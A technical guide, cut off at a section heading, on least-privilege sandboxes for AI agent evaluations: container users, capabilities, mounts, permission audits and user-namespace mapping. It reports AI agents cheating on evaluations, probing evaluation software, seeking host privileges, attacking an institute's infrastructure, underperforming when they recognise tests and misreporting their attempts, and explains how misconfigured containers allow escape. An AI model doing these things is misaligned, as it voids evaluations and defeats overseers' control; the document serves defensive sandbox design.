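# Least-privilege sandboxes for AI agent evaluations: user rights, container capabilities and host mounts

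## What an evaluation sandbox consists of and what least privilege means

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly issuing commands and reading the results. Evaluators measure what an agent can do by giving it a task, such as repairing a program or finding a hidden string on a simulated network, and scoring the outcome. The agent's commands can delete files, start programs and open network connections, so evaluators run them in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment on a machine called the *host*. The host is usually used for other work too. It has its own files, processes and credentials, and sometimes holds the answers to the test.

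How well a sandbox isolates an agent depends on the permissions its builders grant: which user the agent runs as, what it may request from the operating system, and which devices and host files it can access. The principle of least privilege, a computer security rule from the 1970s, limits those permissions to what the task requires.

### One command, from the model to the kernel and back

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) open-source evaluation framework, runs outside the sandbox and sends the agent's commands into it to run, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025). AISI has helped other evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, adopt its sandbox plugins.

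Suppose an agent has to check whether the current directory contains a file named bar.txt. The model cannot read the directory itself, so the text it produces includes a structured request with the name of a file-listing tool and the directory to list. Inspect then calls the function behind the tool and returns the result to the model, as AISI's *Custom Tools* explains. The program that makes these calls is the *harness*.

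The tool's function is ordinary Python code that runs in the harness with the harness's permissions. To get the listing from the sandbox, the function must pass the command `ls` to an interface called `sandbox()`. Docker, the software that manages the sandbox's containers, then starts `ls` as a new process inside the container. The process runs as the user specified by the harness, or as the container's default user if none is specified.

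`ls` cannot read a disk on its own either, so it makes requests, called *system calls*, to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks which process made the request and what that process may see, then returns the file names or an error. Docker passes the output back to the harness, which by default keeps only the last 10 megabytes, and the model reads the result as text in its next round. If the kernel refuses the request, the model normally sees an error message and can try something else. An unexpected failure, such as a lost connection to a remote container, ends that run of the task without any report to the model.

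Once the agent has finished, a *grader* checks whether it completed the task. Inspect's graders, called scorers, also run in the harness, but they can run tests or read the agent's files inside the container.

| Part | Where it runs | Do evaluators trust it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | usually on the provider's servers | no |
| Harness | outside the sandbox | yes |
| Docker service | on the host, normally as root | yes |
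| The agent's commands | in the container | no |
| Kernel | on the host | yes, and every container depends on it |
| Grader | in the harness, sometimes with tests in the container | yes, as long as the agent cannot alter it |

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) describes a growing line of work that treats the model as an untrusted or at best probabilistic component and puts the restrictions in the software around it. The model is distrusted mainly because training has limits, not because of its intentions. Training a model never to do something only makes that behaviour less likely, and how likely it remains depends on the input. A check that refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time still lets an attacker through 1% of the time. When the kernel withholds a permission, the wording of the prompt makes no difference.

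Output from the container is equally untrustworthy, because the agent can print any text and write any file there. According to AISI, this creates a possible future risk that a sandboxed agent could use injection attacks to try to reach Inspect's own Python code.

AISI's *Sandboxing*, the current documentation, warns that setting up a sandbox does not move tools, agents or graders into it. Only the work they request through `sandbox()` runs there. Without that call, the file-listing tool would have listed a directory on the harness's machine. Similarly, a web-search tool still works when the container's network is cut off, because the search happens elsewhere. A review of the container's permissions alone will therefore miss whatever the agent's tools can do outside the container.

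### What a container is

A *container* is a group of ordinary processes on the host that have a restricted view of the system. Several kernel features, each restricting something different, together make the container look like a separate computer from the inside.

Namespaces limit what a process can see. UT Austin's lecture slides *OS isolation* describe them as virtual versions of the kernel's name tables for processes, mounted file systems, networks and users. A program that lists running processes from inside the container sees only the container's processes. Its root directory is the container's own file system, and a host directory appears there only if someone mounts it, which is called a *bind mount*. User namespaces give the container its own set of user IDs, so an account can be the administrator inside the container without having administrator rights outside it.

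Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory and processor time a group of processes can use and how many processes it can contain. These limits keep a program that repeatedly launches copies of itself from starving every other job on the machine. The harness can also clean up after a job by killing its whole group at once, including child processes that would have outlived their parent. In scoring, the harness can use the group's records to tell whether a job ran out of memory or failed its tests.

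Capabilities and seccomp limit what a process may ask of the kernel. Linux divides the powers of *root*, the administrator account with user number 0, into separate *capabilities*, so a process can be root in name and hold only a few of root's powers. A *seccomp profile* is a filter on the system calls themselves. (Older security papers use "capability" for something else, an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a certain object.)

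Even with these restrictions, **the container shares the host's kernel**, which also handles system calls from every other container on the machine. The kernel enforces the restrictions, and it is also what an attacker would most like to control. METR's *Isolation Levels*, the documentation for its evaluation platform, states that code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it. *Hardened runtimes* put a further boundary between the container and the host's kernel. One of them, gVisor, answers the container's system calls with a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program, while a microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

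How much an agent can reach depends on what its container is given access to. The UT Austin slides compare two ways of launching the same software in a container. In the first, the container receives the host's entire file system and the *Docker socket*, the file through which programs send commands to the Docker service. In the second, it receives a read-only copy of the code under test, a temporary scratch space and no network. Both launches use the same kernel mechanisms but differ in the list of things the container receives, which the slides call the delegation list and identify as the real security property. For an evaluation task, this written list of user, capabilities, devices, mounts and network is the task's *permission profile*.

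### The principle of least privilege

The principle of least privilege is older than containers and Linux. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, an informal note written at MIT, credits it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Multics was an early multi-user system, and its developers wanted a version they could certify as secure. Saltzer argued for the principle mainly because it reduces the work of checking. If the program that reads users' commands cannot write to the table of active processes, nobody certifying the part that manages that table needs to read the command program. He wanted the system to rule out even potential connections between programs that didn't need them, as well as removing existing ones. Saltzer had found no serious conflict between the principle and what the system was meant to do. Most violations came from short-term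 programming convenience, as when someone today gives a container full permissions to get rid of an error message.

Saltzer listed five design principles drawn from Multics in a 1974 article, and an expanded tutorial followed a year later, according to *Security Design Principles* (2012). People usually cite the tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main benefit it gives is that this limits the damage from an accident or an error.

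Their list of eight principles includes a companion rule that matters nearly as much for sandboxes: access should be denied by default and granted when someone can justify it, rather than allowed by default and blocked where it looks dangerous. Under the first approach, a missing permission tends to produce a refusal that somebody notices. In an evaluation, it will probably break the task on its first trial run. A mistake under the second approach leaves access open, and normal use may never reveal it, because a sandbox with too many permissions still produces ordinary-looking results.

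The principle needs some adjustment for agents, because in 1975 "the job" belonged to a program that somebody had already written. This is still true of a phone app, whose developer declares the permissions it needs and whose code a reviewer can read to check them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no such fixed program to read. It gets a request in ordinary language and works out the steps as it goes. In their example, a browser agent has to post a comment on one numbered issue in a software project. It needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, and it needs nothing else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions.

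International guidance on agents from 2026 ties least privilege to the task. An agent gets only the permissions that its current task and context require, rather than keeping broad permissions granted at deployment. Its permissions change with the task, and any increase needs explicit authorisation.

Evaluators have a partial advantage over people who deploy agents to the public, because they write the tasks and so know them in advance. But AISI observes that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need in a long task, or how proficient it will be. A narrow profile can therefore block a legitimate solution that the task's author did not think of. This difficulty is the case for a *permissive default*, one broad set of permissions that every task receives whether or not it needs them.

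### What excess permissions put at risk

Universities met a version of this problem when grading programming homework. If a teacher runs a student's program under the teacher's own account, the program can do anything that account can. The UT Austin slides list what a hostile submission could then try: read the teacher's login keys and send them away, rewrite the tests so they all pass, use up the machine's resources, or leave a process running after grading ends. An agent with excess permissions could do much the same, and the harms fall into three groups.

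An agent that can write to host directories can delete or corrupt files unrelated to its task. According to AISI, an agent with write access to even one host directory could also alter configuration files there, giving later evaluations more privileges than intended.

**Exposure of secrets.** A sandbox can reveal a lot even if it contains no passwords or keys. For AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on their own platform and prompted it to find out how and why they had deployed it. At first they blocked all external network access apart from internal proxies to language models. The agent identified the institute from the network configuration and certificates, and inferred an employee's full name from a username in the container's settings. One request returned more than a thousand names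 of fine-tuned models, which the agent used to put together an accurate chronology of the institute's research. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information by another route. Because they had told the agent to search, the experiment shows how much it could find but gives little evidence of how often an agent would search during an ordinary task.

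If an agent can read the answers or change the tests that grade it, a pass is no longer evidence that it can do the task. This can happen without an *escape*, which is when an agent reads, writes or runs something on the host that the sandbox was meant to keep from it. If the grader's files are inside the container and the agent's user can write to them, the result may be worthless even though the host is safe. Exposed information can also make a score misleadingly low. AISI notes that an agent that recognises an evaluation may behave differently or deliberately underperform. Removing every identifying detail may not prevent this, because an unusually empty environment is also a hint.

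### Careless, score-seeking and hostile agents

An agent can issue the same command for different reasons. A careless agent does harm without aiming at anything improper. Anthropic's security guidance for people who deploy agents lists two sources of unintended actions, model error and prompt injection, in which instructions planted in a web page or file redirect the agent. AISI's primary concern in August 2025 was accidental damage to infrastructure. Almost any real restriction helps against a careless agent, because the agent is not looking for a way around it.

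A score-seeking agent pursues its goal by whatever route works, including routes the rules exclude. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) used an automated monitor to review what models did in cybersecurity tasks, and found that every model tested sometimes attempted to cheat without being prompted to. Some searched the internet for solutions, some probed the evaluation software for leaks, and some tried to gain privileges on systems outside the task, including the one they were running on. In one task that the researchers had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

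The monitor could miss cases, so the measured rates are lower bounds. The rates also showed no clear trend with model capability, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter a great deal. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a weaker model is safer to run with loose permissions. Asking the model afterwards is also a weak safeguard, because models did not consistently admit to the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time.

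Least privilege can close only some of these routes. As METR puts it, "isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." Least privilege can put the answer file out of reach, but it cannot stop an agent from hard-coding the expected outputs into its own program, since writing that program is the task.

A hostile agent attacks the sandbox itself. Sometimes evaluators ask it to, because they want to know whether it could break out. AISI reported in March 2026 that models prompted to escape often succeeded against common misconfigurations. A model that attacks its sandbox for its own ends is more worrying, and AISI was researching defences against this in 2025. A score-seeking agent can act on the container in much the same way. The model that attacked AISI's infrastructure was, as far as anyone can tell, still trying to finish its task.

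How much a restriction has to withstand depends on the kind of agent. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that a mechanism that prevents mistakes but that a user can deliberately bypass has little value as protection. A prompt instruction to leave the test files alone is such a mechanism. It may well keep a careless agent away from them, but the cheating that AISI recorded included actions that the task's rules explicitly prohibited.

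## Listing the permissions a task needs

Many agent benchmarks supply a reference solution with each task, usually a script that passes the grader. Running that script under a draft permission profile shows which permissions the profile lacks before any agent attempts the task.

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested restricted permissions on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Under their strictest policy, programs ran as an ordinary user with no capabilities, could not write to system directories, and could connect to only 205 approved domains. The reference solution passed in 50 tasks. For another 32, they wrote a different solution that passed, though in five of these they had to correct the grader. The remaining seven tasks were impossible under this policy, mostly because their instructions required the agent to install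 or write something in a read-only directory.

That policy was the same for every task. An audit of one task can start with an equally strict policy and then add whatever permissions the task turns out to need.

### Auditing one task

1. Read the instructions, the container image, the reference solution and the grader. Note every account, path, port, host and device they use.
2. Start a fresh sandbox with an ordinary user and no capabilities, devices, host mounts or network. Leave only the working directory and `/tmp` writable.
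3. Run the reference solution, then the grader.
4. Record each denial: the command, the error message, and the file, host or system call involved.
5. Clear the denial with the smallest grant that works, or change the image so that the task needs no grant.
6. Write the reason next to the grant.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the solution and the grader both pass. Then remove each grant in turn, and keep only those whose removal breaks something.

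A script often stops at its first denial, so the next denial appears only on the next run. Each run needs a fresh sandbox because leftovers from an earlier run, such as an installed package, can hide a missing permission.

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* includes a Docker command that is a good starting point for step 2. It drops all capabilities, stops processes from gaining privileges later, cuts off the network and makes the container's root file system read-only. But the only writable directories are marked `noexec`, so on coding tasks an agent can compile a program there but can't run it.

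The error message usually shows which restriction caused a failure. In Davidovich and colleagues' sandboxes, a blocked kernel operation returned "operation not permitted", a write to a protected directory returned "read-only file system", and a request to an unapproved domain returned an HTTP 403 error.

A permission error can sometimes be fixed without granting any permission. One reference solution in Terminal-Bench failed because git looked for its user's name in root's home directory. The researchers pointed git at a home directory inside the workspace, and the task passed. Granting whatever permission clears the error can give a task more access than it needs. Coder's *nsjail on Docker* covers a security program that creates namespaces, which Docker's default seccomp profile commonly blocks. The program doesn't need the very broad capability SYS_ADMIN, but granting it saves the user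 from editing the seccomp profile. Coder warns against granting it in production unless it is absolutely necessary. An auditor who meets the same denial should allow the few blocked system calls instead.

After a pass in step 3, auditors should confirm that the reference solution carried out the task, because some graders check very little. One Terminal-Bench task requires agents to count the tokens in an online dataset. The strict policy blocked the download, but agents still passed 13 trials by submitting the expected number.

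Trials can also fail because of a fault in the grader. In another task, the agent has to build the database program SQLite and make it available as a command. Agents running as an ordinary user built it in their workspace, but all 36 trials failed because the grader searched only root's command path. When the researchers let the grader accept the workspace copy as well, 80.6% of trials passed, compared with 97.2% with no restrictions. Giving the agent root would have hidden this fault.

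In the finished profile, a useful reason names the failed step and its error so that a reviewer can repeat the test. METR's *Eval Set Config Reference* similarly lists exceptions to the strict setting as off by default and explains some of them. For instance, the GPU exception is off so that a task can't escape the hardened runtime by requesting a GPU. The profile doesn't cover tools that run outside the sandbox, and AISI's sandboxing protocol treats tooling as a separate axis from host and network isolation.

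### Reading, tracing and tightening

Step 1 of the audit relies on reading, and the later steps rely on tightening permissions until something breaks. Auditors can also trace a known-good run and record every system call it makes.

Reading a sandbox's configuration is quick and can reveal excess permissions that no successful run would expose. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents configure deployment environments, reports that an audit of its sandbox found an early configuration that exposed the grader's Docker socket to the agent's processes. A reference solution would have passed with or without that access.

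But reading the reference solutions also makes the list of needs too long. Davidovich and colleagues found from these solutions that 36 of the 89 tasks used outside hosts, across 30 domains. They left 21 of those domains off the approved list, but this alone made only one task impossible, because the same or equivalent files were available elsewhere. Some reference solutions downloaded tools that the task never used.

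Tracing gives a shorter list. For *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers* (2017), Wan, Lo and colleagues traced eight popular containers, mostly web servers and databases, while running test workloads. Each container used between 66 and 105 different system calls, while Docker's default profile allowed more than 300. No new calls appeared after the first two minutes. The researchers then blocked all other calls and ran 30 separate use cases based on the programs' documentation, none of which attempted a blocked call.

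A trace still records more than the task's own needs. The simplest container Wan and colleagues examined, which prints one message and exits, made 24 system calls, 22 of which came from Docker's start-up code. The recorder may also need more privileges than the program it traces. Kubernetes (2023), a project for running containers on many machines, describes a recorder that turns a single run into a seccomp profile and has to run as root. The recorder should run during the audit and never in the agent's sandbox.

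Red Hat's *Chapter 8. Linux Capabilities and Seccomp* recommends tightening for capabilities, which means dropping them all and then adding back what the program needs. It says that finding the minimum can take some time and testing. Of the three methods, only tightening shows that a grant is necessary, at least for the solution under test. It works less well when a program responds to a denial by silently doing something else. A trace helps in that case, as does a seccomp profile that logs unlisted system calls instead of refusing them. OKD, a Kubernetes distribution, supports such profiles.

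For most tasks, reading followed by tightening should be enough, with a trace kept for failures that produce no clear error.

### Permissions that one solution does not reveal

Wan and colleagues say static analysis sets an upper bound on what a program can do and a trace sets a lower bound. The gap may be small for a database, which repeats the same few operations, but an agent can pick a different program for every step. The researchers met a mild form of this problem with their Python container. Python can do almost anything, so a profile mined from it would have been too broad to be useful, and they traced a web framework running on it instead. A container where an agent has a command line is at least as open-ended as the Python one.

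Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a task in which the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models begin by installing several large data-science packages, while others write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library. Both approaches are valid, but under tight memory limits the installation crashes before the agent has written any of its solution. An auditor whose reference solution used only the standard library would see nothing wrong with those limits or with a blocked package index.

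The remedy is to audit several solutions. The task's author can write a second solution with different tools, and can collect successful runs by earlier agents in a disposable sandbox that holds no secrets. OKD's tools can merge recordings from several containers into one profile, but somebody should read the runs first. Wan and colleagues note that if a container misbehaves while they trace it, the resulting rules will permit the misbehaviour. Similarly, if an agent passed by reading the answer file, its run would add permission to read that file to the profile.

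The author then decides how to handle each extra need. If the solution is legitimate, the author can often supply what it needs in the image, for example by installing the data-science packages in advance, and grant no extra permission. Otherwise the author can add the permission or rule out that solution in the instructions. It also helps to hold back one solution and test it only on the finished profile, much as Wan and colleagues did with their 30 use cases.

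Pilot runs with agents come last. *SentinelBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents that watch websites over long periods, describes running the whole benchmark repeatedly and searching the logs for failures caused by the tasks or environments. This process ended when successive runs turned up few or no new problems. The same stopping rule is sensible for a permission audit.

### Example: fixing a bug in a Python package

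Suppose an agent has to fix a date-parsing bug, and hidden tests check the fix. The reference solution edits one file and reinstalls the package. On the first run, the edit succeeds but the reinstall fails because the image's author installed the package as root in a system directory.

Running the agent as root would fix this, but a smaller change is to rebuild the image with a virtual environment (a private set of Python packages) that the agent's user owns. This works only if the task instructions don't require a particular install location. Two of the seven impossible tasks in Davidovich and colleagues' audit required a system-wide Python installation.

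The hidden tests don't require a mount. The harness for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, has a function that copies files into the container, so it can copy the tests in after the agent finishes.

| Field | Grant | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| User | ordinary user, number 1000 | owns the source code and the virtual environment, which are all the repair changes |
| Capabilities | none | editing files and running tests need none of root's powers |
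| Devices | none beyond the container's defaults | programs expect basic ones such as `/dev/null` |
| Mounts | no host mounts; working directory and `/tmp` writable | the harness copies files in, and the test program writes temporary files |
| Network | none | the image contains every dependency |

Opening the network to Python's package index would let the agent install other tools, and might also let it download a later release of the same package with the bug already fixed.

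### Example: a web service on port 80 beside a database

Here the agent has to make a small web application respond on port 80 and read its records from a PostgreSQL database. The harness starts a web container and a database container and connects them by a private network. The agent works only in the web container, so it doesn't need the Docker socket to start the database.

Linux normally reserves ports below 1024 for processes with the NET_BIND_SERVICE capability, but sandboxes differ. In one of Davidovich and colleagues' solutions, an ordinary user with no capabilities opened port 22. On the Nitro microVMs that METR uses, opening such a port requires both root and the capability. The audit should therefore first test whether an ordinary user can open port 80 without any capabilities. If so, the web container needs neither root nor any capability.

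The profile below is for a sandbox where binding to a port below 1024 fails without the NET_BIND_SERVICE capability. The reference solution, a short Python server, runs there as root with only that capability. A second valid solution uses the web server nginx, which starts as root and switches its worker processes to a less privileged account, so it also needs SETUID and SETGID. The task instructions don't name a server, so the profile should allow both solutions. If the image already contains nginx's directories with the right owners, nginx doesn't need further capabilities to change their ownership.

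| Field | Web container | Database container | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | root | the database's own account | only root can open port 80 here; the database uses a high port |
| Capabilities | NET_BIND_SERVICE, SETUID, SETGID | none | open port 80; let nginx switch its workers to another account |
| Devices | none beyond the defaults | none beyond the defaults | neither program uses hardware directly |
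| Mounts | no host mounts | no host mounts; data on the container's own disk | the records only have to last for one run |
| Network | private network to the database | private network to the web container | the application has to query its records |

The grader can request the page from inside the web container, so the host doesn't have to open a port. The database password should exist only for this task, since the agent has to read it.

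If the port number isn't part of what the task measures, the author can change it to 8080. The web container can then run as an ordinary user with no capabilities on any of these sandboxes.

### Example: training a small model on a GPU

In the third task the agent fine-tunes a small language model on a supplied dataset and saves the result. The first run fails because the training program finds no GPU. Privileged mode would expose the GPU along with every other device on the host, so the profile instead grants one GPU by name.

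The second run fails while loading the model, because the reference solution tries to download the model's weights and the network is off. Two Terminal-Bench reference solutions failed under the strict policy for the same reason. For one of them, Davidovich and colleagues stored the weights where the library looks for them and switched the library to offline mode. The auditor can do the same here and leave the network off.

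| Field | Grant | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| User | ordinary user, number 1000 | training writes only to the agent's own directories |
| Capabilities | none | using a GPU through its driver needs none |
| Devices | one GPU; a larger shared-memory area | the task requires a GPU; data-loading processes pass batches through shared memory |
| Mounts | one host directory, read-only, with the training data and weights | copying large files into each new container would be slow |
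| Network | none | the mounted directory supplies everything the solution downloaded |

The mounted directory must not contain the hidden test set. People often fix a shortage of shared memory by letting the container use the host's, when enlarging the container's own is enough. The audit should run until the program saves its model, because a test that stops after a few training steps won't show whether the program can write to the save directory.

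Giving a task a GPU also weakens its isolation, which this table doesn't show. None of METR's hardened runtimes passes a GPU through, so a container with a GPU shares the host's kernel. If the task also runs untrusted code, METR suggests compensating by removing internet access and monitoring more closely.

### Telling a permission failure from a weak agent

An overly tight profile seldom shows up in the results as a permission problem. On the 82 Terminal-Bench tasks that remained solvable, agents succeeded in 72.5% of runs without restrictions and 65.1% under the strictest policy. Timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%, but agents stopped early barely more often. Someone reading only the scores would conclude that the agents were slow or made mistakes.

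The reference solution is the first thing to check. Of the additional failures, 83.5% came from the 32 tasks whose original reference solution had failed under the policy. The success rate on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose solution was unaffected, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which is within the noise.

Transcripts need careful reading because different faults can look the same. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares three failed tool calls, each of which needs a different repair. In the first, the agent invented an argument. In the second, the outside service was down. In the third, the service sent a malformed reply that the agent didn't check.

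An agent's own explanation can also be wrong. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) attributed 8.8% of 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs to an obstacle in the environment and 30.7% to a false assumption by the agent. In one run, an agent that had to create a shared directory put `sudo` before its commands to run them as root, and got an error that `sudo` was not found. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the directory somewhere else, although the transcript suggests that it was already root. Searching transcripts for "I lack permissions" would have misclassified this failure as a sandbox fault.

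Automated scanners can flag possible missing permissions. UK AISI's transcript tool, Inspect Scout, can have a model look for misconfigured environments that stopped an agent, or search for text patterns, and METR's *Running Scout Scans* includes a scanner for broken environments. Logs from the proxy, firewall or kernel are better evidence than the transcript because they record the denial itself. On METR's platform, if someone forgets to allow a host, connections to it fail inside the run but the harness reports no error.

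The auditor can then replay the denied command without a model, once under the same profile and once with the single missing grant. If the command works only with the grant, the profile caused the denial, but the denial may not have caused the run to fail. On tasks with an unaffected reference solution, 14.4% of runs hit at least one restriction, and the runs that passed hit slightly more restrictions on average than the runs that failed. On tasks whose reference solution had to be replaced, failed runs hit far more.

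It also matters whether the blocked approach was a legitimate way to do the task. The rubric in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) counts a rejected correct solution as a fault in the task, even if the agent made other mistakes. It counts a timeout caused by an inefficient strategy against the agent, but if the agent spent an hour working around a needless restriction, the fault probably lies in the permission profile.

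Memory limits can cause similar failures even when no permission is denied. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiments, infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks when the system killed containers at their exact memory allowance, and 0.5% when memory was uncapped. Evaluators can tell these failures from permission denials by checking the container's memory records.

Some permission failures produce no denial, because the agent expects a restriction and never tries the blocked action. Detecting them takes repeated runs with the suspected permission restored and everything else unchanged. A single extra run is weak evidence. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that scores from single runs of the same benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points with no change in the setup.

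## Choosing between root and an ordinary user

A container's processes run as root unless the image or the harness names another account, and many tasks depend on this. Hawk, the platform that the independent evaluator METR uses to run its evaluations, has a strict isolation level that removes most of root's powers but still lets the agent run as root.

### What root can do inside a container

Root in a default Docker container can change every file in the container's own file system, install software, and run programs as any other account. Docker starts containers with a restricted set of capabilities, so root in a container has fewer powers than root on an ordinary machine. For example, it can't mount a file system or load a kernel module. Docker argues that most containers don't need "real" root, because jobs such as managing hardware and networks happen outside them.

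Root's identity is separate from its powers. The kernel identifies accounts by number, and root is user 0. Every process has a user number and every file has an owner's number, and the kernel compares the two when the process opens the file. The namespaces that hide the host's processes and files from a container don't change these numbers, so root in the container is also user 0 on the host. Kubernetes (2026) explains that an attacker who breaks out of the container through a kernel flaw or a misconfigured mount is then root on the host.

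A container process that runs as root keeps user ID 0 even without any capabilities. If someone mistakenly mounts a host directory that only root may read, the process can still read it, because the kernel treats the process as the directory's owner.

User 1000 in the container is likewise user 1000 on the host, and on many Linux machines that ID belongs to the first person given an account. The overlap does no harm if the container has no host mounts and the agent stays inside it. On a shared machine, an ID that no host account uses is safer.

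### Five options and their settings

The table is ordered from least to most protection for the host. A *pod* is one or more containers that Kubernetes starts as a unit.

| Option | Docker | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Root with default powers | no setting, or `--user 0` if the image names another user | `runAsUser: 0` |
| Root with most powers removed | `--cap-drop ALL`, then `--cap-add` for each exception | `capabilities` with `drop: ["ALL"]`, then `add` for each exception |
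| Ordinary user | `USER 1000` in the image's build file, or `--user 1000` at launch | `runAsUser: 1000` and `runAsNonRoot: true` |
| Root mapped to an unprivileged host user | `"userns-remap": "default"` in `/etc/docker/daemon.json` | `hostUsers: false` |
| Docker service that runs without root | `dockerd-rootless-setuptool.sh install`, run as an ordinary user | no pod setting |

**Root with default powers** is what a sandbox gets when nobody makes a choice. It is also the default at Hawk's standard level.

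Hawk's strict level provides a root user with most powers removed. It drops every capability, then gives root back six for jobs such as changing file ownership and switching users. According to METR, most tasks run at this level without changes.

**An ordinary user** works best when the image names the account. Some images start as root and switch to another account with the `su` command. PythonSpeed's *Less capabilities, more security* points out that switching requires the SETUID capability, so such a container can't drop all its capabilities. Naming the user at launch also works, but somebody has to remember to do it every time. In Kubernetes, `runAsNonRoot` makes the kubelet, the program that starts pods on each machine, refuse any container that would run as root, but it doesn't choose a user.

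**Mapped root** relies on a user namespace, which translates the container's user IDs into different IDs on the host. Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace* recommends running processes as an ordinary user where possible and using this mapping for those that must run as root. The mapping is off by default. Once enabled, it applies to every container that the Docker service starts, except those launched with `--userns=host`. Enabling it also hides images already on the machine, so Docker advises doing so on a new installation.

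The mapping also weakens capabilities, because they apply only inside the namespace. For example, according to Kubernetes' *User Namespaces*, SYS_MODULE, the capability to load kernel modules, has no effect in a mapped pod. Kubernetes also reports that user namespaces made several vulnerabilities rated high or critical impossible to exploit, though it doesn't say how many it examined.

Kubernetes made user namespaces stable in version 1.36. They generally need Linux 6.3 or later and a recent container runtime, the software that creates the containers. The older runtime containerd 1.6 silently ignores the `hostUsers: false` setting. Evaluators can check the user mapping by running `id` in the container and `ps aux` on the host. If the mapping works, the two commands show different users for the same process.

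Docker's **Rootless mode** runs both the Docker service and its containers in a user namespace under an ordinary host account. With mapped root, the service still runs as root on the host, so a flaw in it could give an attacker control of the whole machine. After installation, `docker info` should list `rootless` among the security options. This is worth checking because the old root service may still be running. The nearest Kubernetes setting, `hostUsers: false`, maps the pod's users but doesn't change the account that runs the kubelet.

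Rootless mode has drawbacks for evaluations. Docker's *Troubleshooting* lists slower networking and no support for AppArmor, a kernel feature that restricts what individual programs can do. According to Docker's *Tips*, rootless mode also ignores the flags that limit memory, processor time and the number of processes unless the host has version 2 of control groups and the service manager systemd. Even on hosts with both, usually only the memory and process limits work until an administrator changes the systemd configuration. Memory limits affect which tasks agents can finish, so switching to rootless Docker without checking that the limits work may change the scores as well as the security.

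This ranking applies only to the host. Mapped root can still change anything inside the container, including a grader's files, while an ordinary user can't change files that belong to root. A sandbox can combine both protections by running the agent as user 1000 in a mapped container.

### The mapping in numbers

Suppose Docker's mapping account is `dockremap`, the one that Docker creates for the `default` setting. The host's file `/etc/subuid` then contains a line such as this:

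```text
dockremap:100000:65536
```

The line reserves 65,536 host user numbers for the account, from 100000 to 165535. (A second file, `/etc/subgid`, does the same for groups.) Docker adds the container's user number to the start of the range:

host user = 100000 + container user

Container root, user 0, therefore becomes host user 100000, and container user 1000 becomes 101000. Neither number should belong to a real account, so a process that breaks out as host user 100000 owns only the containers' files on the host. It can still read any host file that is open to every user.

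With `userns-remap`, every container on the same Docker service has the same range of host user IDs. Root in each of two parallel sandboxes is host user 100000, so an agent that broke out of one might be able to change the other's files. Kubernetes gives each pod on a machine its own range, which limits what an escaped process can do to other pods. A custom Kubernetes range must start at a multiple of 65,536, so it can't start at 100000. If a pod's range starts at the lowest permitted number, its root is host user 65536 and its user 1000 is host user 66536.

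In rootless Docker, container root instead becomes the host account that runs Docker, and the reserved range starts with container user 1, according to Docker's *UID/GID mapping*. If host user 1000 runs Docker with the same range, which starts at host user 100000, container root is host user 1000, and container user 1000 is host user 100000 + 1000 − 1 = 100999.

Rootless Docker should run under a separate account that owns nothing else. If an evaluator installs it under a personal login, an agent that breaks out as container root has the evaluator's user ID on the host and can access their login keys and API credentials.

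### Who owns a file in a bind mount

Suppose the harness bind-mounts the host directory `/srv/results` into the container, and a process in the container writes `report.txt` to that directory. The table shows which host user then owns the file.

| Setup | Written by container root | Written by container user 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| No mapping | 0 | 1000 |
| Docker with `userns-remap`, range from 100000 | 100000 | 101000 |
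| Rootless Docker under host user 1000, same range | 1000 | 100999 |
| Kubernetes with `hostUsers: false` | 0 | 1000 |

The first row describes ordinary Docker on Linux. A commenter in GitHub's *Set owner of items created by Docker on the host* explains that a bind-mounted file has the same owner and permissions inside and outside the container. If the agent runs as root, the files it creates there belong to the host's root, and a harness running as an ordinary user may be unable to change them.

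In Kubernetes, files written to a volume get the same owners with user mapping as without it, because Kubernetes also translates the user IDs on mounted files. An early version of the feature changed the owner of every file in a volume before the pod could use it, which was very slow for large volumes. The kernel now translates the IDs when it mounts the volume and leaves the owners on disk unchanged. This makes it easier to share data between pods, but it also means **the mapping doesn't protect a host directory mounted into the pod**. The pod's root user can change files owned by the host's root there unless the mount is read-only.

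Docker's mapping has the opposite problem, since it can block access that the task needs. Suppose `/srv/results` belongs to host user 1001, whose ID isn't mapped into the container. Red Hat explains that the kernel shows such an owner as user 65534, called "nobody". The container's processes, including those running as root, get only the access to the directory that its permissions give every user. They can often read a shared dataset without any changes, but usually can't write to an output directory.

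If the agent runs as user 1000, an administrator can fix this before the run by making host user 101000 the owner of the directory. Making the directory writable for everyone would also clear the error, but every account on the host could then write to it. Having the harness copy results out of the container is simpler and requires no mount.

### What breaks without root

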